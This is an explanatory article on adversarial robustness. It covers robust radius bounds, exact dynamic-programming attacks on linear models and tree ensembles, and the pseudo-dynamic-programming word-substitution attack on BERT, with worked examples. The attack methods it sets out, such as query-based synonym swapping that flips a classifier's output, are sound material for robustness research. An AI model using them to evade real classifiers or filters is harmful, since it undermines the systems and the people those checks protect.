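# Dynamic-programming attacks and the size of a classifier's robust region

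## What is a robust region, and what can an attack say about its size?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. For example, it might label a film review "positive" or "negative", or identify the road sign in a photograph. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which score every class and predict the one with the highest score. Small, deliberate changes to an input can make such a network change a right answer to a wrong one, even where a person would see no reason to change the answer. Researchers showed this for spam filters in 2004 and for image-recognising networks in 2013, and they call the altered input an adversarial example.

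The robust region around a correctly classified input is the region in which no permitted change alters the prediction. Its size measures how much tampering the classifier withstands at that input. The exact size usually takes too much computation to find, so researchers bound it from above and below. For an upper bound, they search for adversarial examples, since the region must end before it reaches one. For a lower bound, they try to prove that some smaller region contains none. Dynamic-programming attacks search for adversarial examples by building up combinations of changes step by step, carrying forward only stored partial results.

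*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from a network trained on film reviews. The network correctly marks "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality" as negative. If "contrived" becomes "engineered", "situations" becomes "circumstances" and "totally" becomes "fully", the network marks the sentence as positive, even though only three of its twelve words have changed and the opinion is the same.

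### Which changes count

Whether the second sentence is an adversarial example depends on the threat model, which defines the changes an attacker may make and how to measure their size. For an input $X$ with true class $y^*$ and predicted class $F(X)$, let $\Omega(X)$ be the set of all versions of $X$ that the threat model permits. If $F(X)=y^*$, an adversarial example is any $X'$ in $\Omega(X)$ with $F(X')\neq y^*$.

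For text, the usual rules let the attacker replace words but not insert, delete or reorder them. Each position in the sentence has a fixed substitution set, a list of words that may replace the original. One common way to build this set, which *S-GBT* (2026) follows, is to take the original word's nearest neighbours in an embedding, a table that gives every word a list of numbers so that related words lie close together. In *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022) took synonyms from a lexical database, ranked them by closeness in an embedding and kept the top five for each position.

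For word substitutions, the size of a change is the number of words replaced, which is the L0 distance. A twenty-word review with five substitutes at every position has $6^{20}$ permitted versions, about 3.7 quadrillion, but only 4,851 of them differ from the original in at most two words.

The definition assumes that every permitted version has the same true class as the original, and how often that is true depends on the quality of the substitution lists. When Jin and colleagues asked people to label original and altered film reviews, the labels agreed in 92% of cases. Some swaps produce nonsense, as when their program changed "shows the ransom money" to "testify the ransom money". In tasks that depend on exact meaning, replacing "kid" with "girl" can change the right answer, in which case the classifier isn't wrong to change its answer.

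The rules also affect the results a great deal. Jin and colleagues' attack, TextFooler, drew on up to fifty candidates per word and cut the accuracy of BERT, a language model from 2018, from 86.0% to 11.5% on film reviews, so it succeeded on about 87% of the reviews BERT had classified correctly. Yang and colleagues ran the same attack on the same collection of reviews, but used their five-word lists and changed at most a quarter of the words, and it succeeded on 34%. The two groups trained their own copies of BERT, which may explain part of the gap, but most of it probably comes from the rules, so a robustness figure means little unless the threat model is reported with it.

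For images, the corresponding rule lets an attacker change at most $k$ pixels, each to any value in the permitted range. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) counts a pixel once even if its red, green and blue values all change. Choosing which pixels to change is already a large problem, because a 28 × 28 image has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels.

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks*, point out that replacing up to $t$ words is a similar problem, provided the network embeds each word independently. They enclose a word and its substitutes in a box of numerical values and treat the word's position like a pixel. A proof that covers the whole box covers all these substitutes, but the box also contains points that correspond to no word, so an adversarial point inside it may not correspond to any sentence.

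Two other distances are common for images. The L2 distance is ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared changes. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single value:

$$\|X'-X\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (X'_i-X_i)^2},\qquad \|X'-X\|_\infty=\max_i |X'_i-X_i|.$$

Distance measures can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. In a grey 28 × 28 image with brightness from 0 to 1, changing four pixels by 0.5 each gives an L0 distance of 4, an L2 distance of 1 and an L-infinity distance of 0.5. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.02 each gives distances of 784, 0.56 and 0.02. The second change is invisible to most people and is smaller in L2 and L-infinity, but a limit of a few changed pixels would rule it out.

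For a sense of scale, *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018) shows a traffic-sign image that a network classifies as "go right or straight" and another, at an L2 distance of 0.88 from the first, that it classifies as "go left or straight". None of these distances fully captures what looks similar to a person. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, defends them on the narrower ground that they make the attacker's power explicit and reproducible.

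### The radius and its two bounds

The margin shows how close a prediction is to changing. It is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class:

$$m(X')=F_{y^*}(X')-\max_{j\neq y^*}F_j(X').$$

The prediction is right as long as the margin, the correct class's score minus the highest other score, is above zero. If the three scores for an image are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, with the correct class first, the margin is 0.3, and an attacker has to close that gap with the changes the rules allow.

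Now let $\Omega_r(X)$ be the permitted versions of $X$ at distance $r$ or less. The classifier is robust at $X$ up to $r$ if the margin stays above zero on all of $\Omega_r(X)$, and the robust radius is the largest such $r$:

$$R(X)=\max\{\,r:\ m(X')>0\ \text{ for every } X'\in\Omega_r(X)\,\}.$$

When the radius of a robust region is measured in number of changes, it is 0 if a single swap can flip the prediction. If no permitted combination of swaps can flip it, the radius is the number of positions the attacker may change.

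Finding the adversarial example with the fewest changes is NP-hard for neural networks in general, as Yang and colleagues note, so no known method does it quickly in every case. Bounds are easier to get. The sets $\Omega_1(X),\Omega_2(X),\dots$ sit inside one another, so one adversarial example with $a$ changed words rules out every radius from $a$ upwards. In the other direction, a certificate is a proof that no adversarial example exists within some distance $c$, whatever the method behind the proof. Together they give

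$$c\ \le\ R(X)\ \le\ a-1.$$

If an attack flips the prediction on a review by changing four words, and a proof shows that no one-word change can flip it, the radius is 1, 2 or 3. It is 1 if the attack missed a two-word change that flips the prediction. More adversarial examples with four or more changes would not narrow this range. An example with three changes would rule out 3, and a proof covering every two-word change would rule out 1. Together they would show that the radius is 2.

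This is why the number of changes matters more here than whether the attack succeeds, and why Yang and colleagues designed their pseudo-dynamic-programming attack to change as few words as possible. A simple first check on any attack is to put the original words back one at a time and see whether the prediction stays wrong. But even if all four swaps are necessary, three quite different swaps might also make the prediction wrong.

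The gap between the bounds contains real sentences that nobody yet knows to be safe or unsafe. La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, using distances in the embedding instead of word counts. In their example, replacing "strange" with "odd" is proven safe. "Timeless" lies farther away than the proof covers but closer than the nearest adversarial example found, so the method cannot guarantee that substituting it is safe.

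A failed attack doesn't show whether the classifier is robust or the search missed an input that would fool it. Zhao lists some reasons a search can miss on images: the attack may be too weak, the optimisation may be poorly conditioned, or the network's gradients (the rates at which its output changes with its input) may be masked, so that they give the search no useful direction.

An attack on a text classifier can fail even when adversarial examples exist. Yang and colleagues compared searches on 956 film reviews that BERT classified correctly. TextFooler found adversarial examples for 323 of them, and another search, under identical rules, found them for 580. TextFooler therefore missed adversarial examples for at least 257 reviews. Studies of defences have also long mistaken an attack's failure for robustness. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards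 institute, describes a history of defences that looked good against weak attacks until stronger ones broke them. One group of researchers circumvented thirteen defences.

A failed search for adversarial examples proves that none exist within distance $r$ only if it tries every permitted version of the text within that distance. This is feasible for short texts and small $r$.

### Two ways of counting

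Papers define the radius differently, and when distance is measured as a number of changes, the two definitions below give values that differ by one. Wu and colleagues define the "maximum safe radius" as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Yang and colleagues define the "maximum robustness radius" as the largest distance at which the classifier is still safe, and the formula above uses this definition. If the nearest adversarial example changes four words, the maximum safe radius is 4 and the maximum robustness radius is 3.

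For L2 and L-infinity distances, the two conventions give the same radius, because safe distances can come arbitrarily close to the nearest adversarial example. The inequality then has no "minus one", so an adversarial example at L2 distance 0.88 means that the radius is at most 0.88. The conventions differ only when the distance is a count, such as the number of changed words or pixels. An attack that changes four words gives an upper bound of 4 under one convention and 3 under the other, so bounds from papers that use different conventions need converting before they can be compared.

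### One input or a whole test set

The radius describes a single input, whereas most published tables report robust accuracy, the share of a test set that the classifier gets right and keeps right under every permitted change within a fixed budget. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) distinguish two questions: how badly the classifier can perform under a fixed attack budget, and what budget would cause a given failure.

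When changes are counted, robust accuracy at budget $k$ is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and whose radius is at least $k$. Yang and colleagues found exact figures for BERT on 200 sampled film reviews by trying the permitted combinations of swaps. The prediction survived every one-word swap in 80% of the reviews, every change of up to two words in 60%, up to three in 43.5% and up to four in 32.5%. Subtracting neighbouring figures gives a radius of 0 for 20% of the reviews, 1 for another 20%, 2 for 16.5%, 3 for 11%, and 4 or more for the rest. The figure for a budget of four alone doesn't distinguish a review that one synonym can flip from a review whose prediction survives any three changes.

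La Malfa and colleagues suggest the mean radius over a set of inputs as a measure of the whole network, but two classifiers with the same mean radius can differ in robust accuracy. Suppose one classifier has radius 2 at every input and another has radius 0 at half of them and 4 at the other half. Both have a mean radius of 2. At a budget of two changes, the first has a robust accuracy of 100% and the second 50%. At a budget of four, the first falls to 0% and the second stays at 50%.

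The two-sided bound also applies to test sets. Accuracy after an attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because the attack may have missed some vulnerable inputs, and the share of inputs with a certificate is a lower bound. Jin and colleagues' 11.5% for BERT is therefore an upper bound under their rules.

### What the attacker can see

Attacks also differ in how much access to the classifier they use. A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients, which show which small changes would lower the margin fastest. An attacker with score access can only submit inputs and read the scores. TextFooler uses score access. It deletes each word in turn, measures how far the correct class's score falls, and attacks the most influential words first. Against BERT, it needed an average of 166 queries for short film reviews and 1,134 for long ones.

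Label-only access is the most restrictive of the three. The attacker sees only the predicted class, so a modification that almost changes the prediction looks the same as one that has no effect. Attacks still succeed, for instance by starting from a misclassified input and moving along the boundary between the classes towards the original input. NIST reports that recent attacks without access to the network's internals typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

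An attacker's access to the classifier affects how easily they can find an adversarial example, but the robust radius depends only on the classifier, the input and the permitted changes. If swapping four words flips a prediction, the upper bound on the radius is the same whether the attacker found the swaps using gradients, using scores or by chance. A certificate also holds whether the attacker has the weights or sees only labels.

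## When does dynamic programming find the nearest adversarial example exactly?

A text with $n$ positions and $m$ substitutes for each has $(m+1)^n$ permitted versions, because each position either keeps its word or takes one of the $m$ substitutes. Of these, $\binom{n}{k}m^k$ change exactly $k$ words. With five substitutes per position, a 100-word review has about $6.5\times10^{77}$ versions, and 2.45 billion of them change exactly four words.

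Dynamic programming replaces a search through all the altered versions of an input with a series of smaller problems. It solves each one once, stores the answer in a table and combines the answers. The result is exact only if the full problem has optimal substructure, meaning that a best solution consists of best solutions to its parts. The search for adversarial examples has this structure for some classifiers, but not for most neural networks.

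### When every change has a fixed effect

The easiest classifier to attack exactly has two classes and computes its score by adding a separate contribution from each word or feature. Each substitution then lowers the margin by a fixed amount, regardless of the others, and the attacker needs a set of substitutions that together lower the margin by at least its original value.

If all changes count equally toward the distance, as they do under the L0 distance, the attacker doesn't need a table. The attacker finds the most damaging substitute at each position, then makes these changes from largest effect to smallest until the margin is gone. No other set of $k$ changes can do more damage than the $k$ with the largest effects. For the 100-word review, the attacker calculates 500 effects and sorts a list of 100. With more than two classes, the attacker repeats the procedure against each wrong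 class and keeps the smallest set of changes.

Dynamic programming finds the nearest adversarial example exactly for classifiers that include perceptrons, which compare a single weighted sum with a threshold. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) shows that finding the fewest feature changes that flip a perceptron's prediction takes polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

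It also covers ensembles of decision stumps, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied in *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees*. A stump tests one feature against one threshold and outputs one of two scores, and the ensemble adds up the scores. Grouping the stumps by feature turns the total into a sum with one term per feature, so the attacker can find the worst change to each feature separately and then sort these changes.

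Wang and colleagues ran this exact check on ensembles of 20 stumps they had trained to resist small changes to every feature at once. On a breast-cancer dataset, 95.6% of test cases were misclassified or had a single feature that could flip the prediction. The figure was 100% on a diabetes dataset, but only 4.5% for the ensemble that told handwritten 1s from 5s. On average, more than three pixels could change without altering that ensemble's prediction.

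### Unequal costs and the knapsack problem

Picking the change with the largest effect first can fail when changes differ in size. Under the L2 distance, for instance, one feature may have to move further than another to cross a threshold. In that case, the attacker's task is a version of the 0-1 knapsack problem, where the goal is to find the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. Here each item is a change, its value is how much it lowers the margin, and its weight is its size.

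Let change $i$ lower the margin by $e_i$ at a whole-number cost $c_i$, and let $V[i,b]$ be the largest reduction possible using only the first $i$ changes and a budget of $b$. With no changes available the reduction is zero, so $V[0,b]=0$. After that,

$$V[i,b]=\max\{\,V[i-1,b],\ \ V[i-1,\,b-c_i]+e_i\,\},$$

where the second option applies only if $c_i\le b$. The first option leaves change $i$ out and the second makes it. This is exact because $e_i$ is fixed. If the best set includes change $i$, the rest of the set must be the best use of the remaining budget, since otherwise a better use of that budget would improve the whole set.

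Suppose the margin is 1.0 and there are three possible changes: A lowers it by 0.6 at a cost of 3, while B and C each lower it by 0.5 at a cost of 2. The table fills in row by row:

| Changes available | Budget 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| A, B | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

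The bottom row first reaches 1.0 at a budget of 4, which is enough for B and C. An attacker who started with the change that has the largest effect would take A and then B, which requires a budget of 5. Undoing A and B one at a time wouldn't reveal the solution with a budget of 4, because A and B are both necessary once C is left out.

Sorting by effect per unit of cost works in this example, because B and C each score 0.25 and A scores 0.2. But if the margin were 0.6, it would pick B and C at a total cost of 4, when A alone is enough at a cost of 3. The bottom row gives the right answer for this margin too.

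If the changes have equal effects and differ only in how much of the budget they use, taking those that use the least first is enough. Massena and colleagues encounter this case in networks that label every pixel of an image. They count each pixel the attacker flips as one unit of value, so the attacker flips the most pixels by starting with those that need the least budget.

For 100 changes and a budget of 50, the table has about 5,000 entries, whereas there are about $10^{30}$ possible sets of changes. However, the table's size depends on the numerical value of the budget. If the amount of budget each change uses is given to six decimal places, a budget of 1 becomes a million steps. Algorithms like this, which are fast when the numbers involved are small but not in general, are called pseudo-polynomial.

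Wang and colleagues prove that this difficulty is unavoidable for stump ensembles when the distance is $L_p$ with $p$ above zero and finite. This distance is the $p$-th root of the summed $p$-th powers of the changes, so L2 is one case and L1, the plain sum of the changes, is another. The proof turns any knapsack problem into an attack on an ensemble:

- Each item of weight $w_i$ and value $v_i$ becomes a stump on its own feature. Moving that feature by $w_i^{1/p}$ lowers the score by $v_i$.
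- The ensemble's starting score is the value $D$ that the items have to reach, and the attacker's budget is $C^{1/p}$, where $C$ is the weight limit.

The attacker can reduce the score to zero only if some set of items weighs at most $C$ and is worth at least $D$. A fast exact check for every stump ensemble would therefore solve every knapsack problem quickly. Knapsack is NP-complete, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any problem in that class.

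Wang and colleagues get around this by rounding. They divide the budget into small steps and round in the attacker's favour, so the worst score they calculate may be lower than the true one but never higher. If that score is still positive, the prediction is certainly robust. If it isn't, the input may or may not have an adversarial example. The method is therefore sound but incomplete, because it can't prove every robust case.

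Rounding loses very little accuracy in practice. On five datasets, using the L1 distance, the share of inputs that the method failed to prove safe was within 0.1 percentage points of the exact figure. The method ran 40 to 120 times faster than mixed-integer programming, an exact method whose running time can grow exponentially. Rounding against the attacker would turn the same table into an attack. Every successful set of changes it found would be within the distance limit, though a smaller one might exist.

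### Trees that don't share features

A full decision tree tests several features in turn and ends at a leaf, which holds a score. A boosted ensemble adds the scores of many trees. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an input starts at a leaf scoring 0.2 in one tree. The attacker can change one feature by 1 to reach a leaf scoring 0.3, or change another by 5 to reach a leaf scoring 0.8. The better option depends on what the attacker can do in the other trees.

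In an ordinary ensemble, the table isn't enough to make this choice, because two trees may test the same feature at nearby thresholds. A change that helps the attacker in one tree may then also alter the result of the other, perhaps to the attacker's disadvantage. Calzavara and colleagues avoid this by restricting training. In their "large-spread" ensembles, any two thresholds for the same feature in different trees are more than twice the attacker's budget apart, so a permitted change to one feature can affect at most one tree. Under the L0 distance, where a changed feature can take any value, this means that no two trees may share a feature.

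An attack on the ensemble then splits into separate attacks on its trees. Let $M[i,b]$ be the attacker's largest total gain from the first $i$ trees with budget $b$. If reaching leaf $\ell$ of tree $i$ costs $c_\ell$ and gains $g_\ell$, then

$$M[i,b]=\max\Big\{M[i-1,b],\ \max_{\ell:\,c_\ell\le b}\big(M[i-1,\,b-c_\ell]+g_\ell\big)\Big\}.$$

The only difference from the knapsack recurrence is that the attacker may pick one leaf from each tree. If its effects were fixed, word substitution would have the same form, with positions in place of trees and substitutes in place of leaves.

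The restriction reduces accuracy only slightly. On a spam dataset, accuracy fell from 99% to 96% under the L0 distance, and robust accuracy at three changed features was 79%. Checking 500 cases took 2 seconds, compared with 902 seconds for mixed-integer programming on an ordinary ensemble of the same size. For images of the digits 2 and 6, accuracy stayed at 99% and robust accuracy at three changed pixels was 96%. The ordinary ensemble's robust accuracy was at most 65%, so the restriction seems to have made the classifier more robust as well as easier to check.

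The L-infinity case is easier still because every feature can use the full budget, so the attacker takes the best reachable leaf in each tree. For L1, L2 and similar distances, Calzavara and colleagues prove that the problem remains NP-hard even for large-spread ensembles. Their theorem also includes L0, but that part of the proof doesn't work because it represents a number $s$ by a tree that tests $s$ features. A 20-digit number would need a tree with at least $10^{19}$ tests, so the conversion doesn't take polynomial time. Their algorithm solves the L0 case in polynomial time, because the attacker never needs to change more features than the ensemble tests, which keeps the table small relative to the model.

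Ordinary ensembles remain hard to check exactly. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) found that checking time grew exponentially with model size. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) applied mixed-integer programming to tree ensembles that detect network intrusions. The solver found 55 successful evasions. It left 49 cases undecided because it ran out of time or its solution didn't fool the actual model.

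### Exact answers when changes interact

A table is exact if each change has a fixed effect, but it can also be exact when effects vary. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* gives an exact method for free binary decision diagrams, which are tree-like charts of yes/no tests in which no path tests the same feature twice. Working up from the leaves, the method stores at each node the fewest changes needed to reach a leaf of the wrong class from there. To calculate this number, it takes the stored number for each of the two branches, adds one for the branch that the original input wouldn't follow, and keeps the smaller result. This is exact because the best way to continue from a node doesn't depend on the changes made higher up, even though those changes affect whether a later change has any effect.

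*Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) applies the same idea to a decision tree that averages its output over random alterations of the input. Each yes/no feature keeps its value with probability $\alpha$ and flips with probability $1-\alpha$, so the input reaches every leaf with some probability. If the tree uses each feature only once, changing a feature swaps these two probabilities at a single node.

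Suppose $\alpha=0.8$ and a tree with two tests outputs 1 only if an input passes both. For an input that does, the average output is $0.8\times0.8=0.64$, which is above one half, so the prediction is class 1. Changing either feature alone lowers the average to $0.2\times0.8=0.16$, a fall of 0.48. Changing both lowers it to 0.04, a fall of 0.60 rather than the 0.96 we would get if the effects were additive.

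The table is exact anyway. For each node and each number of changes $r$, Lee and colleagues store the lowest average output the attacker can produce below that node. To fill in an entry, they try every way of dividing the $r$ changes between the two branches, both with and without changing the node's own feature. The branches share no features, and the node's output is a weighted average of theirs, so the attacker always does best by minimizing each branch's output for its share of the changes.

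Lee and colleagues tested this on a dataset of molecules described by 1,024 yes/no features, each recording whether a chemical substructure is present. One change was always enough to flip an ordinary decision tree's output, and the smoothed tree was consistently more robust. They also compared the exact worst case with a general guarantee that assumes nothing about the classifier. With one change allowed, their figures for the predicted probability differed by 0.36 on average, so using the tree's structure made a large difference. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) also uses a knapsack table with random alterations, but to calculate a certificate.

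### Working backward through a network's layers

Dynamic programming can also divide a problem by network layer instead of by changes to the input. Adams, Patanè and colleagues (2023) do this in *BNN-DP* to bound the predictions of Bayesian neural networks for every input in a region. These networks have probability distributions in place of fixed weights and predict the average output over those distributions.

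Let $z$ be the values entering a layer, $W_k$ the random weights of layer $k$, $\phi_k$ the function that the network applies to the values before they enter layer $k$, and $h$ the function that turns final scores into class probabilities. Leaving out the constants that each layer adds, the recursion starts at the last layer, $K$, and works backward:

$$V_K(z)=\mathbb{E}[h(W_Kz)],\qquad V_{k-1}(z)=\mathbb{E}[V_k(\phi_k(W_{k-1}z))].$$

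Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the random weights of one layer, and $V_0(x)$ is the network's prediction for input $x$. The recursion is exact because the weights of different layers are independent, so each step has to average over only one layer.

The values $z$ are real numbers, so no table can list them all, and the functions $V_k$ are too complicated to minimise exactly. Adams and colleagues instead bound each $V_k$ above and below with simpler functions made of flat pieces, and pass these bounds back through the layers. This gives a certified radius rather than the nearest adversarial example.

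For a network with one hidden layer of 64 units, trained on handwritten digits, the average certified L-infinity radius was 0.0150, compared with 0.0090 for an earlier method. With three hidden layers of 256 units, the averages were 0.0018 and 0.0009. The average running time for these digit networks was 15 seconds, compared with 859 seconds for the earlier method. The earlier method certified larger radii for convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, but it ignores weights far from their average, so its radii don't hold for the whole distribution of weights.

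### Attacks as optimal control

Zhu (2018), in *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning*, places attacks in the more general framework of optimal control, the study of how to steer a system to a goal at the lowest cost. In an attack on a trained classifier, the state is the current input, the controls are the attacker's changes, and the cost is the distance from the original input, plus an infinite penalty if the final prediction is still correct.

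Zhu lists two styles of solution. One is dynamic programming, and the other is the Pontryagin minimum principle, which gives conditions that any optimal sequence of actions must meet. For word swaps, dynamic programming would use the equation

$$J(X)=\min_u\{\,c(u)+J(X_u)\,\},$$

where $J(X)$ is the lowest cost of reaching a misclassified text from $X$, $u$ is a swap with cost $c(u)$, and $X_u$ is the text after that swap. $J$ is zero for texts that the classifier already gets wrong.

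This equation is exact for any classifier, but its table needs an entry for every permitted text, so it is no smaller than the original search space. The knapsack table is small because it doesn't need to record which changes the attacker has already made. The budget spent and the reduction achieved are enough to choose the remaining changes.

Zhu acknowledges that this view assumes costs add up over the steps, which is true of the number of changed words but not of the L-infinity distance. A typical image attack changes all the pixels at once, so it has only one step and gains little from methods designed for sequences. The framework also does not provide an efficient solution, because the systems involved are usually highly nonlinear.

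### Why ordinary neural networks break the method

In a neural network, the effect of one change usually depends on the others. Many networks contain units that output zero until their combined input passes a threshold, so two changes that have no effect separately can have a large effect together.

Suppose a text has a margin of 1.0 and three words the attacker can swap. Swapping the first lowers the margin by 0.4. Swapping only the second or only the third doesn't change the margin, but swapping both lowers it by 1.2. A single unit, $1.2\max(0,\,s_2+s_3-1)$, is enough to produce this joint effect, where $s_i$ is 1 if the attacker has swapped word $i$ and 0 otherwise. The nearest adversarial example swaps the second and third words.

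A dynamic-programming table goes through the words in order and keeps only the best combination for each number of swaps. After two words, its best single swap is the first word, so it discards the swap of the second word alone. When it reaches the third word, it can no longer build the pair that works. It finds an adversarial example only with all three swaps, which gives a valid but inexact upper bound of 2 on the robust radius, when the true radius is 1. Yang and colleagues' pseudo-dynamic-programming attack builds up combinations even when swaps interact like this, so it can also miss the nearest adversarial example.

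A better dynamic-programming table is unlikely to solve this problem efficiently in general. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* proves that finding the fewest changes to yes/no features needed to change the output is NP-complete for multilayer perceptrons, which are basic neural networks with hidden layers. The proof is a reduction from vertex cover, the problem of choosing the fewest points in a diagram so that every line has a chosen point on at least one end.

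A network can represent that problem with one feature per point, which starts at 0, and one hidden unit per line, which outputs $\max(0,\,1-x_u-x_v)$, where $x_u$ and $x_v$ are the features at the line's two ends. The prediction flips when the sum of these outputs falls below one half. A line whose ends are both unchanged contributes 1, so the attacker has to change at least one end of every line. The smallest set of changes that flips the prediction is therefore a smallest vertex cover. This holds even if a changed feature can take any value between 0 and 1, as a pixel can.

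*Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Wu and colleagues, 2018) states that computing the L0 radius of a neural network is NP-hard. This is correct, but the printed proof doesn't establish it. The proof counts how many times a simple grid search would have to run the network, which is $(1+1/\epsilon)^n$ for $n$ features and a grid spacing of $\epsilon$. For a 28 × 28 image and a spacing of 0.1, this number has 817 digits. The count shows that the grid search is slow, but it doesn't rule out a faster method. A reduction such as the one from vertex cover does make a generally fast method unlikely.

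NP-hardness also describes the worst case, and particular networks and inputs may be much easier. Calzavara and colleagues saw this with tree ensembles, where a general verifier with no guarantee of speed needed up to 57 minutes for 500 images of clothing but at most 4 seconds for 500 handwritten digits. They had no clear explanation for the difference. For neural networks, Ruan and colleagues calculate upper and lower bounds that tighten as the computation continues.

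## How does the dynamic-programming attack on word substitutions work?

The pseudo-dynamic-programming attack (PDP) by Yang and colleagues works through a text one position at a time, keeps a fixed number of promising altered texts after each step, and stops when one of them fools the classifier. Like exact dynamic programming, it discards partial solutions, but it does not guarantee that the discarded ones were unnecessary.

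### The recurrence

PDP needs only the classifier's scores. Let $T_t$ be the set of texts after $t$ steps, where $T_0$ contains just the original text. Let $S_p$ contain the original word at position $p$ and all its permitted substitutes. Then

$$T_t=\mathrm{Top}_K(T_{t-1})\times S_{p^*}.$$

$\mathrm{Top}_K$ keeps the $K$ texts with the lowest score for the correct class. The multiplication sign means that the attack copies each of these texts once for every word in $S_{p^*}$ and puts that word at position $p^*$. A full step goes as follows:

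1. Keep the $K$ texts in $T_{t-1}$ with the lowest correct-class scores and forget the rest.
2. Draw some of the kept texts at random, favouring those with lower scores. In each, try every substitute at every position not yet considered. Choose as $p^*$ the position where one swap brings the correct class's score lowest.
3. Build $T_t$ by putting every word in $S_{p^*}$ into every kept text.
4. If the classifier gets any text in $T_t$ wrong, and that text is within the limit on changed words, return it and stop. Otherwise, remove $p^*$ from the list of positions and start the next step.

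The attack fails if it runs out of positions.

Since $S_p$ includes the original word, each kept text also enters the next set unchanged. The step number $t$ therefore counts the positions considered, and a text in $T_t$ may have anywhere from 0 to $t$ swaps. If at most a quarter of the words can be swapped, a 20-word review can have up to five swaps. The attack can still succeed after its fifth step, but only with a text that has the original word in at least one of the positions considered.

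Yang and colleagues added the look-ahead in step 2 because an adversarial example found early has few swaps. The look-ahead also lets PDP account for interactions between words, such as when swapping one word makes another more important. PDP ranks the remaining positions again after every step, whereas TextFooler ranks the words once, using the original text.

An attacker who wants a particular wrong class can use the same procedure but keep the texts that score highest for that class. A white-box attacker can use gradients to choose positions, which avoids most of the look-ahead's queries.

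### How many queries it takes

The look-ahead accounts for most of the queries. With $m$ positions, $v$ substitutes at each and $s$ sampled texts, step $t$ needs about $sv(m-t+1)$ queries, so a search that runs to the end needs about

$$sv\,\frac{m(m+1)}{2}.$$

Scoring the new texts adds at most $Kv$ queries per step. Yang and colleagues therefore give a worst-case running time of $n^2$ times the time the classifier takes to process one text, where $n$ is the number of words.

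For a 20-word review with five substitutes per word and one sampled text, a full search needs 1,050 look-ahead queries. For a 215-word review, a full search needs 116,100, but one that succeeds at the fifth step needs only 5,325. PDP uses considerably more queries because it updates its ranking. Ranking the words once and then trying each word's substitutes in turn would take at most about 1,300 queries for the 215-word review.

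PDP can run in polynomial time because it isn't guaranteed to find the smallest adversarial example. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work for the claim that finding the smallest one is hard, rather than proving it themselves, and they add that counting all the adversarial examples is even harder.

Checking every text within a fixed number of swaps provably takes polynomial time, because the number of such texts grows no faster than a power of the text's length. But the size of the exponent matters in practice. A 215-word review with five substitutes per word has about 204 million versions with three swaps and about 54 billion with four.

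### What makes it "pseudo"

Without $\mathrm{Top}_K$, the recurrence would be an exhaustive search. It would produce every permitted text by the last step, so the attacker could pick the adversarial example with the fewest swaps, and the result would be exact.

Yang and colleagues call their method pseudo-dynamic programming (PDP) because its shortened recurrence resembles a dynamic-programming equation but lacks its guarantee. In the knapsack table, a discarded set of changes is never better than the one that replaces it, whatever changes come later. PDP, however, may discard a text that has a high correct-class score now but is one swap away from misclassification.

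If each swap in a two-class problem lowered the margin by a fixed amount, regardless of the other swaps, PDP would find the smallest adversarial example even with $K=1$. The look-ahead would pick the swaps with the largest effects first, which is the exact method for such classifiers. PDP's errors come from swaps whose effects depend on each other.

### A pair of swaps that the search misses

Suppose a text has a margin of 1.0, and swaps A, B and C are at three different positions. Alone, A lowers the margin by 0.5, and B and C lower it by 0.1 each. B and C together lower it by 1.1, and adding A to any combination lowers it by another 0.5. The smallest adversarial example uses B and C, so the robust radius is 1.

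With $K=1$, PDP goes through these steps:

| Step | Swap considered | Margins of the texts in the set | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | No swap: 1.0; A: 0.5 | Keeps A |
| 2 | B | A: 0.5; A and B: 0.4 | Keeps A and B |
| 3 | C | A and B: 0.4; A, B and C: −0.6 | Returns A, B and C |

At step 2, B and C look equally good, and choosing C first would lead to the same result. The attack reports three swaps, which gives a valid but loose upper bound of 2 on the radius.

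Setting $K=2$ doesn't help. After step 2, the set contains the original text, A alone, B alone, and A with B. A with B and A alone have the two lowest margins, so PDP drops B. With $K=3$ it keeps B, and step 3 produces both the pair and the triple. The published algorithm then returns the "best" adversarial example but doesn't define "best". For a tight bound, it has to mean the example with the fewest swaps, because choosing the lowest margin would return the triple instead of the pair.

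A table with one cell for each number of swaps would also drop B if each cell held only one text, but two texts per cell would be enough to keep it.

Putting original words back would also fix the result here, because the text is still misclassified once A is undone. But suppose two more swaps, D and E, each lower the margin by 0.3 regardless of the others. PDP now takes A, D and E in that order and stops with a total reduction of 1.1. Undoing any of the three restores the correct prediction, so no original word can be put back, and PDP misses the pair B and C.

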